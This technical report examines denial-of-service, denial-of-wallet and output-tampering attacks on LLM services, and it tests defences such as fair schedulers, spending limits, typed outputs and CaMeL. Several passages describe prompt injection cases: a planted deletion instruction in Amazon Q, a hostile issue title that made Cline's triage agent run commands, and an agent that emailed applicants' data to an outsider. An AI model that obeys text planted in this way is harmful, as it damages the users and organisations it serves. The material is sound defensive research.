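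A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility on Telegram for the outage. OpenAI did not name an attacker in its notice, and a group that seeks publicity has good reason to claim any outage it can. In October 2024, US prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running the group, so it was real and did attack large companies, which makes its claim more credible but does not prove it.

On 27 January 2025, as its chatbot reached the top of Apple's US download chart, the Chinese company DeepSeek temporarily limited new registrations, citing "large-scale malicious attacks". Existing users could still log in. DeepSeek did not publish traffic figures or identify the attackers. XLab, a laboratory at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, later reported that attacks had begun in early January and that two botnets, networks of hijacked devices, were added at the end of the month. This supports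 DeepSeek's account, but the company was also gaining millions of genuine users that week, and nobody has published figures that separate their traffic from the attacks.

Neither company specified in its notice whether the hostile traffic reached the models or only the network in front of them. Botnets normally attack the network, as they do with any popular website. These incidents are therefore good evidence that people deliberately flood AI services, but they don't indicate that anyone has used Fill and Squeeze or ThinkTrap outside a laboratory.

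On 23 July 2026, automatic DDoS protection caused part of an OpenAI outage. According to OpenAI (2026), the outage began when an infrastructure provider's maintenance system changed more network devices than intended and cut off traffic to one region. Service began to recover at 11:16 Pacific time, but the provider's DDoS protection then activated in other regions and dropped OpenAI's traffic. Service was fully restored at 14:26, so this second disruption may account for almost half of the outage, which lasted six hours and 42 minutes.

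OpenAI reports no attack that day and doesn't explain what triggered the protection. The rush of traffic after the first repair is a likely cause, since engineers had to raise the network's limits as well as lift the protection. If so, an attacker could cause a short interruption and let the victim's returning customers trigger the protection.

A refused request can also mislead the customer about the cause. OpenAI reports that on 2 June 2026 its coding tool Codex wrongly rejected requests with the standard code for "too many requests". A developer whose program received this code would reasonably conclude that the program had exceeded its limit. OpenAI traced another outage to a configuration update that was incompatible with an internal service, which could then no longer retrieve users' data. Customers saw failed logins, as they might have during an attack.

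### Bills from stolen access

Denial-of-wallet attacks have occurred in practice, mostly in a form that needs no specially crafted prompts. The attacker steals a company's access key and uses its AI models at the company's expense. In May 2024 the cloud-security company Sysdig described such a case and named the practice "LLMjacking". Intruders had broken into a system through a known flaw in Laravel, a web framework, stolen its cloud credentials, and checked which AI services they could access with them. Sysdig also found signs that the intruders meant to sell this access to others.

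Sysdig estimated that a victim could face costs of more than $46,000 a day in the worst case, where the thief uses Anthropic's Claude 2 models at their full quota all day. Later in 2024, Sysdig raised the figure to more than $100,000 for a newer and more expensive model.

In 2024 Permiso, another security company, deliberately leaked a key for Amazon's cloud and recorded how thieves used it, a technique called a honeypot. Over two days the thieves made more than 75,000 successful calls to models, mostly for sexual role-play, apparently on behalf of a chat service with paying customers. At that rate, the bill would reach $46,000 a day only if each call cost about $1.20, far more than a typical chat message costs. Real thefts may therefore cost much less than the $46,000 ceiling, although one honeypot is weak evidence about the largest cases.

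Pillar Security reported in January 2026 that its honeypots had recorded about 35,000 attack sessions in roughly 40 days. It linked some of them to a marketplace that resold access to other people's models. A session can be anything from a quick check for an open server to heavy use, so the count can't be converted into a financial cost. All three companies sell protection against such thefts, which gives them a reason to publicise large figures, but they are also among the few organisations that run honeypots.

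In a December 2024 lawsuit, Microsoft accused ten unnamed people of using API keys stolen from its paying customers to generate harmful images through its OpenAI service.

Unlike other denial-of-wallet attackers, these thieves steal keys to get something they can use or sell. The victim's loss is a by-product, and the thief would prefer that the victim not notice. The theft could still cause an outage. If role-play on the stolen key used up the insurer's quota, the provider would refuse the insurer's own requests and its claims would be delayed.

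### Planted instructions in software pipelines

In July 2025 an intruder exploited an access token with excessive permissions in the automated build system for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, and added text directing the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon published the altered Visual Studio Code extension as an official update. The extension had close to a million installations.

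Amazon confirmed the break-in and the altered release. According to its security bulletin, a syntax error kept the planted code from running, and no customer's systems changed. The intruder told the news site 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's poor security, but the only evidence for that motive is the intruder's own statement. An ordinary permissions mistake let the planted text in, and no model was fooled.

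The developers of Cline, another coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort the problem reports that anyone can post on their public project page. On 9 February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan (not the Khan who collected the overruns) showed that a hostile report title could make this agent run commands. An attacker could then tamper with files that other automated jobs reused, and so reach the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

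Eight days later, somebody used a stolen credential to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, the personal assistant from the earlier experiments. About 4,000 people or machines downloaded it in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. Cline confirmed both the theft and the unauthorised release, and Khan traced the theft to the flaw he had described. The direct damage was small because OpenClaw is not malware, but the intruder could have installed any other program.

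Like the insurer's pipeline, Cline's agent gave a stranger's text too many privileges. But neither published case involved a model filling in a record that another program then accepted as true, so they don't show that anyone has used planted text to obtain a false payment.

### Why the records can't give a ratio

Most of the outages in this section that have a published explanation were accidents rather than attacks. Cloudflare's database change, the Memphis failure and OpenAI's maintenance, routing and configuration errors all happened without an attacker. An operator prepared only for hostile traffic would not have been ready for them. A percentage would be misleading, though, because accidents and attacks become public in different ways.

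Large outages are hard to hide because thousands of users complain at once, but providers still decide how to describe them. Chu and colleagues explain that OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes when it calculates availability. By that method, the 5,185 minutes of outage recorded for ChatGPT between February 2023 and August 2024 count as 2,744. This understates the downtime for a customer, such as an insurer, whose requests all fail during a partial outage.

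Companies can mistake a fault for an attack, or report an attack as a fault. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack for understandable technical reasons and corrected themselves the same day. A less open company might not correct the suspicion, because an attack is less embarrassing than a faulty database query. Another might describe an attack as "elevated errors" to avoid inviting more attacks. Attackers also exaggerate, and a group risks little by falsely claiming responsibility for an outage.

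Secondary sources introduce further errors. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, lists Google's Gemini among the services that failed on 3 September and says the companies confirmed the disruptions. CircleID found no confirmation from Google. A researcher who counts incidents from databases of this kind would record a four-company outage based on users' complaints.

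Attacks that leave the service running are the least visible. Both Microsoft studies examined the causes of severe incidents only, so they would probably exclude an attack that slowly drained one customer's budget. They might include a successful Fill and Squeeze attack, but engineers would record the cause as exhausted resources or timeouts unless they looked for an attacker. Customers whose keys are stolen often settle the bill privately with the provider, and the case becomes public only if they complain.

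False output is even less likely to appear in incident records. If a garage's hidden text led to an inflated payment, the model provider's servers would have worked normally, so the provider would have no incident to record. The insurer might never discover the overpayment. If it did, it would probably record it as ordinary insurance fraud.

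## Tests of limits on tokens, queues and spending

A limit of 60 requests per minute allows a tenant 30,000 tokens per minute if each request contains 500, and 6 million if each contains 100,000. Both sizes fall within the range that Nixon and colleagues found on one commercial platform, so a limit on requests does little to bound the work a tenant can demand. It also wastes capacity, because it restricts a busy tenant even when the processors are idle (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, 2024).

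### Which limit bounds which attack

Operators can instead limit what a request consumes. Each of the limits below applies to one tenant at a time.

| Limit for each tenant | Attack it bounds | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per request | Oversized emails and attachments | Short prompts with very long answers |
| Output tokens per request | AutoDoS, ThinkTrap and other attacks that stretch one answer | Agents that make many calls |
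| Tokens per minute | Floods of requests of any size | A few long requests that hold memory |
| Requests running at once, or tokens held in the KV cache | Fill and Squeeze | The same attack from several accounts |
| Spending per session or per day | Denial of wallet | An outage once the money runs out |

Limiting tokens per minute instead of requests does not account for how long each token stays in memory. Suppose a provider allows every tenant 30,000 tokens per minute on the 48-gigabyte card from the earlier calculations. The insurer could use its allowance for 17 ordinary claims per minute, which would occupy less than 3% of the KV cache on average. An attacker could use the same allowance for three requests per minute that each produce an 8,000-token answer. On a busy server each of these requests runs for nearly seven minutes, so about 20 run at once and hold about 60% of the cache.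 The attacker pays less than four cents per minute.

If the provider also capped answers at 500 tokens, the attacker's share of the cache would fall to about 6%. But the provider can't impose that cap on everyone, because other customers need long answers. The insurer can cap the answers to its own requests, which limits its bill but doesn't protect the memory it shares with other tenants.

### Fair scheduling with the Virtual Token Counter

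Sheng and colleagues proposed the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), a scheduler that divides the server's work among tenants and doesn't turn any of them away. It replaces first-come order with the following procedure:

1. Every tenant has a counter that starts at zero.
2. When memory is free, the scheduler finds the waiting tenant with the lowest counter and admits that tenant's oldest request. It adds the request's input tokens, multiplied by a weight, to the counter. It repeats this until the next request doesn't fit.
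3. After every generation step, it adds the new output tokens to their tenants' counters. Output tokens usually have a higher weight because they cost more to produce.
4. When a tenant with no waiting requests sends a new one, the scheduler raises that tenant's counter to at least the lowest counter among the tenants already waiting.

The third step lets the scheduler work without knowing in advance how long an answer will be. The fourth prevents a tenant from saving up credit while idle and then flooding the server.

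With weights of 1 for input tokens and 3 for output tokens, which match the example prices, an ordinary claim adds 2,100 to the insurer's counter. A request with the same input length but an 8,000-token answer adds 25,500 to the attacker's counter. If both always have requests waiting, the insurer gets about 12 claims processed for each of the attacker's long answers.

Sheng and colleagues prove that the difference in service between two such tenants never exceeds:

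2 × max(input weight × longest input, output weight × cache size in tokens)

On the example card, this comes to 1.08 million weighted tokens, or about 514 ordinary claims, which the card needs about 47 seconds to process. The insurer could fall at most that far behind the attacker, however long the overload lasts. They also prove that no scheduler that always fills free memory and never interrupts a running request can improve on this bound by more than a factor of two.

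The researchers added VTC to an existing serving program in about 100 lines of code. They compared it with first-come, first-served order, limits on requests per minute and a version without the fourth step, using artificial workloads and recorded traffic from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models. Under VTC, the gap in service between two overloaded tenants stayed bounded, consistent with the proof, while every alternative failed in at least one workload.

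These tests predate Fill and Squeeze by two years, and Wang and colleagues did not run their attack against VTC. VTC's design suggests it would give only partial protection, because it decides which requests enter the batch but does not preempt those already running. An attacker could fill the cache while nobody else is waiting, and other users' requests would have to wait for the attacker's long answers to finish. A large request can still block smaller ones, because the second step stops at the first request that doesn't fit.

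The token weights also understate how much memory long answers use. The 8,000-token answer uses 136 times as much memory over time as an ordinary claim, but it adds only about 12 times as much to the counter. If the attacker's and insurer's counters were equal, the attacker would still use about 11 times as much memory over time. VTC accepts other formulas, so an operator could count memory over time instead, using the formula from Nie and colleagues.

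Sharing a server equally between accounts can also be unfair to the people using it. If an attacker has nine accounts and the insurer has one, the attacker gets 90% of the server. VTC can give some accounts larger shares, which would help a provider favor established customers over new accounts.

Later schedulers address some of these problems. *Equinox* (2025) argues that token counts aren't a universal measure of fairness. It keeps one counter for fairness to users and another for resource use, and uses predictions to balance them. *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) notes that long requests slow down short ones in the same batch. Its scheduler admits a new request only if the batch still meets a fairness constraint.

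The main analysis in the 2026 paper assumes that the scheduler knows each answer's length on admission. That is a poor assumption when an attacker uses ordinary-looking questions to get long answers. Sheng and colleagues also tested a version of VTC that predicts length from a tenant's last five answers. An attacker could mislead it by first sending five requests that produce short answers, but the damage would be limited because the scheduler corrects the counter as tokens are generated.

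### Countermeasures to Fill and Squeeze

Wang and colleagues discuss several ways to weaken their own attack, but they measured only one of them directly.

| Countermeasure | Evidence | Gap or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Memory quota for each customer | Argument | The provider has to recognize one customer behind several accounts |
| Hard cap on output | Comparison between models, with no test of different caps | Customers lose long answers |
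| Letting later requests pass a blocked one | Argument | Large honest requests may wait longer, and the attacker can fill the gaps with small ones |
| Preempting the largest request instead of the newest | Argument | Honest customers with long documents lose work |
| Buffered streaming, which hides when each token appears | Argument | Readers see text later, and the attack continues without timing information |
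| More processors | Experiment with up to eight cards | Hardware is expensive, and the attack's strength was fixed |

The memory quota addresses the cause most directly. If no customer may hold more than a quarter of the cache, one customer can't fill it, but an attacker with four unconnected accounts can. Sheng and colleagues considered this measure and found it could leave memory idle while requests wait. A provider would therefore lose capacity even on days without an attack.

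The evidence for output caps comes from Llama 3.1, the model on which Fill and Squeeze failed to delay other users' first tokens. That model also tends to end answers early, so the result can't show how much its context limit contributed to the failure. Even when short answers prevent a queue, the attacker's traffic can slow other users' text. In this test, their time per output token rose from 32 to 54 milliseconds.

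Buffering would have almost no downside for the insurer, since its database program needs the complete record anyway, but it would not stop the attack. In the component tests, an attacker who sent only long requests, without adjusting to the server's state, still caused almost 30% of the full attack's delay. This gives a rough idea of how much delay an attacker could still cause on a buffered server.

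The evidence is strongest for adding hardware. Besides the earlier result with eight cards, even going from two cards to four cut waiting times substantially, because the attacker kept paying for long requests but never triggered repeated preemption.

### PD3F: recognizing hostile requests and cutting them short

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on AutoDoS, describe in *PD3F* a system that tries to identify hostile requests by the resources they use. After each request, the system compares the running time, peak memory, processor use, input length and output length with those of past honest requests. One score measures how much the request consumed, and another measures how closely its profile resembles normal use.

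A user's reputation drops sharply if both scores are abnormal and rises if both are normal. The scheduler serves the users with the best reputations first. Users with poor reputations also get a lower output limit, which falls from the system's maximum towards twice the average answer length. Once an answer passes the limit, PD3F makes the end-of-text marker more likely, especially if the text has become repetitive.

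A new account starts with a normal reputation and the full output limit, so its first hostile request runs without interference. An attacker with a hundred new accounts could send a hundred such requests.

The researchers tested PD3F on six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families against AutoDoS, P-DoS and an attack with optimised prompts. Ten honest users sent five requests each. In most comparisons, PD3F completed more than four times as many honest requests per minute as serving requests in order of arrival, and more than twice as many as serving users in turn. Under AutoDoS, the gain over order of arrival was nearly 500%. Total throughput, including hostile requests, rose by 160% on the smaller Llama model but by only 23% on the largest Qwen model.

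These gains probably overstate what PD3F would add to a modern server. The test server handled one request at a time, so under first-come order each long answer delayed every request behind it. Continuous batching already prevents much of this delay, and the researchers did not compare PD3F with a server that uses it.

PD3F can also slow legitimate requests when there is no attack. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, throughput fell from 0.63 to 0.38 requests per minute, a loss of 40%. On the other five models, the change ranged from a 5% loss to a 24% gain. Zhang and colleagues describe performance as comparable overall, but that description does not fit the large Llama model.

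The paper uses "FPR" for the share of flagged requests that were honest, whereas the usual false-positive rate is the share of honest requests that get flagged. By the paper's measure, errors were 5 to 7% on Mistral and below 1% on the other models. This measure depends on how common attacks are. If one test request in six was hostile, as the throughput figures suggest, the AutoDoS result on Mistral means that PD3F flagged about 1% of honest requests. At that rate, in a service where one request in a thousand is hostile, about 11 out of 12 flags would be false.

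The researchers also tested whether PD3F makes answers to legitimate questions less accurate, using 100 questions from each of three standard tests. Average accuracy fell by four percentage points on Mistral and on the smaller Qwen model, and rose by ten on the smaller Llama. Because accuracy changed this much in both directions, the differences seem to be mostly chance. The questions also have short answers, so the results don't cover customers who legitimately need a long report.

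### Four limits on an agent

An agent can run up a bill through many short answers, none of which would look suspicious to a system like PD3F. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues therefore placed four limits in the program around the model, which checks them before every new call. These are the medium settings:

| Limit | The program stops the agent after |
|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 input tokens in one call or 50,000 in a session |
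| Growth | An increase of 10,000 input tokens between calls, or of 2,000 if that is also more than three times the first call's input |
| Repeated calls | Five consecutive rounds of tool calls, three calls in one round or 15 in total |
| Spending | $0.10 in a session |

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against strict, medium and relaxed versions of these limits, and all three stopped every attack. The growth limit mattered most. Without it, the other limits still stopped the attacks, but for five of the six attack types the program acted several calls later and the attacks cost 4 to 15 times as much.

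A simpler rule, a single ceiling of 20,000 input tokens, also stopped all six attack types in a replay and interrupted none of 1,050 honest sessions. It acted later, after 4.7 calls on average compared with 2.3 for a version of the growth limit. The ceiling takes one line of configuration and would be a good start for an operator with no limits.

Recorded attacks can't adapt, whereas a real attacker who noticed the growth limit could return smaller pages. The researchers therefore wrote six attack scripts designed to stay below that limit, and the other three limits stopped them all. The most expensive script cost $0.105, slightly over the spending limit, because the program can't undo the call that crosses it. These scripts were also fixed in advance, so they don't show what an attacker could learn by probing a running agent.

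An attacker who stays just inside the limits can still waste money. If a compromised price service drove every claim to the $0.10 limit, a thousand claims would cost about $100. The same number of claims would cost about $715 under the median attack without limits, and about $14 in honest sessions in the same study.

Tests with live models gave similar results. In one set of 25 attack sessions, the limits stopped 23, and a provider's cap on message size stopped the other two before the limits could. In another test, with Mistral, the limits blocked all ten attack sessions and let all 20 honest tasks finish. These samples are small, and limits that block only about three in four attacks could still block ten out of ten. The honest tasks were also short, with only four steps each.

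### What the limits cost honest users

Longer tasks fared much worse. The medium limit on repeated calls interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps, always at the sixth round. The researchers then changed the rule so that the number of rounds mattered only when the conversation was also growing abnormally. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows and, combined with the other limits, still stopped the recorded attacks. The unchanged $0.10 spending limit interrupted seven of the 60 workflows.

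Another test examined only the spending limit. With a fixed limit of $0.10, the agent completed 13 of 24 workflows, and the limit stopped nine. Each of those nine had already reached nine of its ten milestones, so the operator paid almost the full price for unfinished work. A second version raised the limit to as much as $0.16 when the program could verify progress. It completed 22 workflows and stopped none early. But it could also spend 60% more, and the researchers acknowledge that their comparison can't show whether the progress checks or the higher limit made the difference.

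The growth limit caused far fewer false alarms. It interrupted two of the 1,050 honest sessions, both of which began with an unusually small prompt.

### How many tool servers have such limits

Zhang and colleagues also searched 3,830 public code repositories for servers and connection software that use the Model Context Protocol. A quick scan of some of each repository's files found a confirmed safeguard in only 1.9%. Because the scan was partial, the researchers also read the full code of 95 randomly chosen repositories and found at least one safeguard in 17 (18%). Nine limited repeated steps, seven limited the rate of requests, five limited prompt size and one limited spending. Some had more than one of these limits, but none had all four.

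The audit is limited evidence about agents because the program around the model, not the tool server, decides whether to send results back to the model and pay for them again. Zhang and colleagues argue that the limits belong in that program, and the maintainers of the protocol's Python library said the same when they closed the researchers' report of the risk. An operator could connect an agent that has all four limits to a tool server that has none. The audit also can't detect limits that operators set outside the code. The 18% therefore doesn't measure the share of agents with protection, but it does show that operators can't count on the tool server to provide it.

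### How a spending cap becomes an outage

Zhang and colleagues note that if an agent has no budget, an attack makes its costs grow, and if it has one, the attack can stop the agent before it finishes its task. Kelly and colleagues had described this trade-off earlier for serverless computing.

Suppose the insurer spends about a dollar a day to process 1,000 claims and sets a daily cap of $10. About 780 hostile emails that each trigger an 8,000-token answer would use up the cap. If they arrived overnight, the insurer couldn't process any claims the next day. Raising the cap to $100 would increase the number of emails needed to about 7,800, but the insurer could then lose $100 a day. Keeping the $10 cap and limiting each answer to 500 tokens would protect the insurer nearly as well without the extra exposure, because an attacker would need more than 6,600 emails to reach the cap.

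The insurer could also reserve part of its budget for emails from addresses that match an existing policy. A stranger's junk mail couldn't use up that part, but hostile text in a garage's estimate could, because honest customers would send the estimate from matching addresses.

When customers share a spending cap, an attack on one can cut off service to all of them. If a software company handled claims for five insurers through one provider account with a cap of $50 a day, around 3,900 hostile emails to one insurer would exhaust the cap, and the other four would lose service too. One of the insurers could also cause this itself, either deliberately or through a badly configured agent.

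Five separate caps of $10 would confine the outage to one insurer. But after a hailstorm, an insurer with many genuine claims might reach its cap while the others' money sat unused. VTC solves a similar problem with processors by letting busy tenants use whatever the others leave idle. This works less well for money, because a processor is free again once a request finishes, whereas spent money isn't replaced until the next day. Zhang and colleagues set their budgets per session, so their tests don't show how a budget shared between tenants would behave.

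### OWASP's advice compared with the tests

OWASP's 2025 entry on unbounded consumption recommended limits on input size, the number of requests from each source, and queued work, as well as timeouts and designs that keep part of a service running under heavy load. Unbounded consumption then rose in OWASP's 2026 ranking.

The tests most clearly support limits on input size, since one ceiling on prompt size stopped every type of recorded attack on agents. That ceiling would not stop a short prompt that produces a long answer, so an operator also needs a cap on output. The simulation by Isaacs and colleagues supports limits on queued work, because a server with a short queue recovered from overload and one with a long queue did not. It modelled a general server rather than one running a language model.

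The earlier calculation on retries showed that timeouts are riskier than they seem. A timeout saves money only if it also cancels the provider's work.

Limiting the number of requests has the weakest support. It can slow a simple flood, but it does little against an attack like Fill and Squeeze, which needs few requests.

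## Tests of designs that contain bad output and component failure

Limits on tokens and spending do not stop a short, cheap answer that contains a harmful value. To contain the damage, an operator can treat a model's output as untrusted input to the next program, as a website treats text that visitors type into a form. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, set a stricter rule for agents: once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The insurer cannot fully obey this rule, because it pays small claims automatically and takes the amount from the claimant's email, but it can limit what an email can do.

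### One claim through five checks

After the model reads the email about the dented door and returns its record, the insurer first checks the type of each field. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets a model that reads untrusted text pass on only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. None of these can hold an instruction. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) also allows dates. If the insurer's policy numbers contain only digits, its whole record fits these types, and no sentence from the email can reach the next program.

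| Check | Output it stops | Output that still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Typed fields | An amount in words, a missing recommendation, a sentence in the policy-number field | Any value of the right type |
| Range checks | A $50,000 claim on a policy that covers $20,000, or an accident dated next month | $950 for a $400 dent |
| Fixed query with parameters | Text that would alter the database command | Any value that the database stores as data |
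| Database account that can only insert | Commands that delete tables or edit existing claims | A false new claim |
| Human approval above $1,000 | Large false claims, if the clerk notices them | $950 for a $400 dent |

Jacob and colleagues tested typed fields on agents for shopping, scheduling and fixing bugs, and the success rate of prompt injection fell to zero. The shopping agent, for example, reduced each customer review to two scores from 0 to 10 and used the medians, so one hostile review had little influence. However, their definition of prompt injection excludes misleading values, so the zero success rate does not cover attacks that supply a false value such as $950.

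A number can't contain a database command, so the fixed query and the restricted account matter mainly when an earlier check has a bug. Such bugs are easy to make. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compares four versions of a program that checks an agent's actions before they run, using 33 working attack variants such as an extra recipient in a list or a number written as text. A plain list of permitted tools would have admitted 27 of them. Simple checks on the values admitted 18, more careful checks admitted 6, and permissions tied to the specific task admitted 1.

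The researchers also ran 156 attacks on each of two small open models from the Qwen2.5 family. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of the runs, but the task-specific permissions allowed it in only 1.3% and 7.7%. In the researchers' simulations, the attacks that got through used permitted actions with false content, such as a false report. They note that more checks on the values can't reduce these attacks.

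The remaining option is human approval, which would cost the insurer $5,000 a day if clerks reviewed all 1,000 daily claims at $5 each. The insurer could instead lower the limit for automatic payment from $1,000 to $500, so that a clerk would see the false $950. If clerks caught every false amount, the extra reviews would save more than they cost as long as more than one in 110 of the newly reviewed claims was inflated by $550. An attacker who learned of the new limit could still collect smaller sums from more claims.

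Human reviewers also make mistakes, especially when they are tired. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an attacker who keeps submitting requests to a reviewer with no automatic checks beforehand, and the attacker nearly always succeeded. The simulation relied on assumptions about the reviewer rather than tests with a real person, but a simple calculation supports the same conclusion. Someone who misses one bad request in ten has a 90% chance of approving at least one of 22 such requests. In the simulation, automatically refusing requests after a fixed number limited this risk.

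### Four defences for a chatbot with a database

Pedro and colleagues tested four defences against their database attacks. They took an existing program for online shops, filled it with 212,404 books and about two million reviews, and added a chatbot that used GPT-3.5. All seven attacks worked on the unprotected shop, and the defences together stopped them all.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks it stopped | Added delay |
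|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted database rights | The chatbot's connection can only read | The four that change or delete data | Negligible |
| Query rewriting | A program limits each query to rows that the current user may see | The two that read other users' data | 1.87 milliseconds |
| Preloaded data | The user's own data is already in the prompt, so the model has no need to query for it | The two that read other users' data | 0.7 milliseconds |
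| Second model as checker | It reads the query results and stops the chatbot if they seem to contain an attack | The planted false answer and the planted change of email address | About 0.4 seconds |

Each defence leaves gaps. The researchers consider permissions on whole tables too coarse to protect individual rows. PostgreSQL, the database they used, also offers row-level rules that might replace query rewriting, but the researchers did not test them. Query rewriting protects only the tables that a developer remembers to list. Preloading data uses extra tokens, and an attacker could still request other users' rows if the chatbot kept access to them.

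The checker is itself a model that reads hostile text, so an attacker may be able to manipulate it too. Pedro and colleagues call it a partial measure. They did not measure how often it blocks legitimate answers, or whether an attacker who knew about the defences could get around them. The checker increased response time by 8 to 20%, which would matter little when processing an insurance claim.

Of the seven attacks, the planted false answer most resembles a false claim record, and only the checker stopped it. The other three defences restrict what the chatbot may do with the database, but it can give a false answer without breaking those restrictions. An insurer could therefore adopt those three defences, which are the most reliable, and still pay $950 for the dent.

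### Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of actions

An agent needs further protection because the model chooses which actions to take. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues catalogue six designs that restrict this choice:

- **Action selector:** the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results.
- **Plan, then execute:** the model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text.
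- **Map-reduce:** a separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, so a hostile document affects only its own result.
- **Dual LLM:** one model plans and uses tools, while another, without tools, reads untrusted text. The planner handles the results as sealed variables that it cannot open.
- **Code, then execute:** the planner writes a complete program in advance.
- **Context minimisation:** software deletes the user's message from the model's input before the model writes its final answer.

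"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" analyzes ten applications without testing them and describes the drawbacks of each design. For instance, an agent that never sees the results of its database queries is safe from instructions planted in the database, but it can't judge whether those results answer the question.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known system of the fifth kind. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

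1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, a quarantined model without tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before every tool call, the interpreter applies rules to these labels and allows or refuses the call.

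### How much work CaMeL still completes

On AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with provable security, while an undefended system completed 84%, according to Aljumaily and colleagues.

Later tests found much larger losses. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, used 112 professional tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four specialised agents. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, wrote 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it learns more. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested attacks that alter a value in a task instead of replacing the task. (They are not the team that tested spending limits.)

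| Test | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks, without and with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, five models | Varies by model | 21.6 percentage points fewer on average | Not measured on these tasks |
| Li and colleagues, four models | 10 to 60% | 0% | 12 to 38%, then 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, five models | 95.3% | 13.3% | 17.0%, then 1.3% |

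CaMeL's zero in *AgentDyn* follows from the choice of tasks. CaMeL fixes its program before it reads anything, so it can't do work that requires a new plan halfway through. Li and colleagues counted only six such tasks in AgentDojo, whereas all of their own tasks require replanning. Insurance claims go through the same few steps every time, so the insurer would lose little by using a fixed plan. Ordinary code could even hold that plan, with no planning model. An agent that negotiated with garages would lose far more, because it would have to change its plan as it went.

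Stronger models lose less performance under the restrictions. The loss averaged 13.4 points for the two strongest models in the first test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. In the third test, some of the security may come from inactivity, because an agent that completes so few tasks gives an attacker few opportunities.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. A coordinating agent included a summary of the database in its message to a second agent, which was supposed to send the summary to a colleague. The second agent treated the whole message as its user's request, and its planner added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

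The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In 949 attacks on each of five models, the average success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with separate channels. The 12.9% average comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection.

Combining defences does not always help. *DefenseComposer* (2026) explains that one defence can change text that another needs. For example, markers that label untrusted text can corrupt an identifier, and a filter can delete the evidence that justifies an action. At the insurer, a marker inside a policy number could make the typed-field check reject a legitimate claim.

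### Why a protected plan can still carry a false value

A plan fixes the agent's actions, but the agent learns many of the values for those actions only when it reads the untrusted text. *PlanGuard* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to pay the bill in an email. A planner that can't read the email can confirm that the user wants a payment, but it has no independent figure to check the amount against. *SPA* (2026) notes that an attacker's bank account can enter a transfer the same way, even if the agent follows every step of the plan and the text contains no hidden instruction.

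Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters. In one of their 90 cases, a customer requests a refund for a damaged item, and the shop's order record authorises $899.99. The customer's evidence cites an invented rule that adds $175 for repairs. An agent that accepts this rule uses the right tool and pays the right person at the right point in the plan, but the amount, $1,074.99, is wrong.

Defences that check each action against a plan or a list of permissions therefore caught very little. Two such systems, DRIFT and Progent, blocked 0% to 9.7% of the altered actions in tests on two models. DRIFT's filter for removing suspicious text worked better. It cut attacks that openly state the attacker's goal from 15.0% to 2.4%, but attacks that misstate a fact only from 18.6% to 12.1%.

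CaMeL did better because Zhang and colleagues wrote rules that allow an amount only from a trusted field, such as the one in the order record, whereas Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without such rules. These rules work when a trustworthy record contains the correct value. The insurer has no such record for the dent. Both the email and the estimate come from people who may gain from a higher figure, so a rule that blocked all amounts from untrusted sources would block every claim.

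The insurer could create a trusted source, such as a table of usual repair prices by car and type of damage. It could then automatically pay claims up to the listed price and send larger ones to a clerk. If the table listed $450 for a dented door, a false claim of $950 would go to a clerk, and a false claim of $440 would cost the insurer $40.

### When the AI component stops working

Output checks do not help when a component produces no output. Engineers have several standard measures for components that fail or slow down, but the evidence for them is uneven. The tests listed here used general servers or mathematical models of servers, not pipelines with an AI component.

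| Measure | Use at the insurer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The claims program stops waiting after 30 seconds | Calculation, and Microsoft's records of requests that finished after a timeout |
| Circuit breaker | After five failures in a row, the program sends only one test request a minute | Engineering practice |
| Separate resource pools | Emails from strangers cannot occupy the workers reserved for known customers | Cloudflare's operating experience |
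| Limited retries with random delay | One layer retries, at most twice, at irregular and growing intervals | Calculation for the limit, a mathematical model for growing intervals, engineering practice for the random part |
| Queue | Claims wait until the model is available again | Simulation of an overloaded server |
| Simpler fallback | An ordinary program acknowledges the email and passes it to a clerk | Engineering practice |

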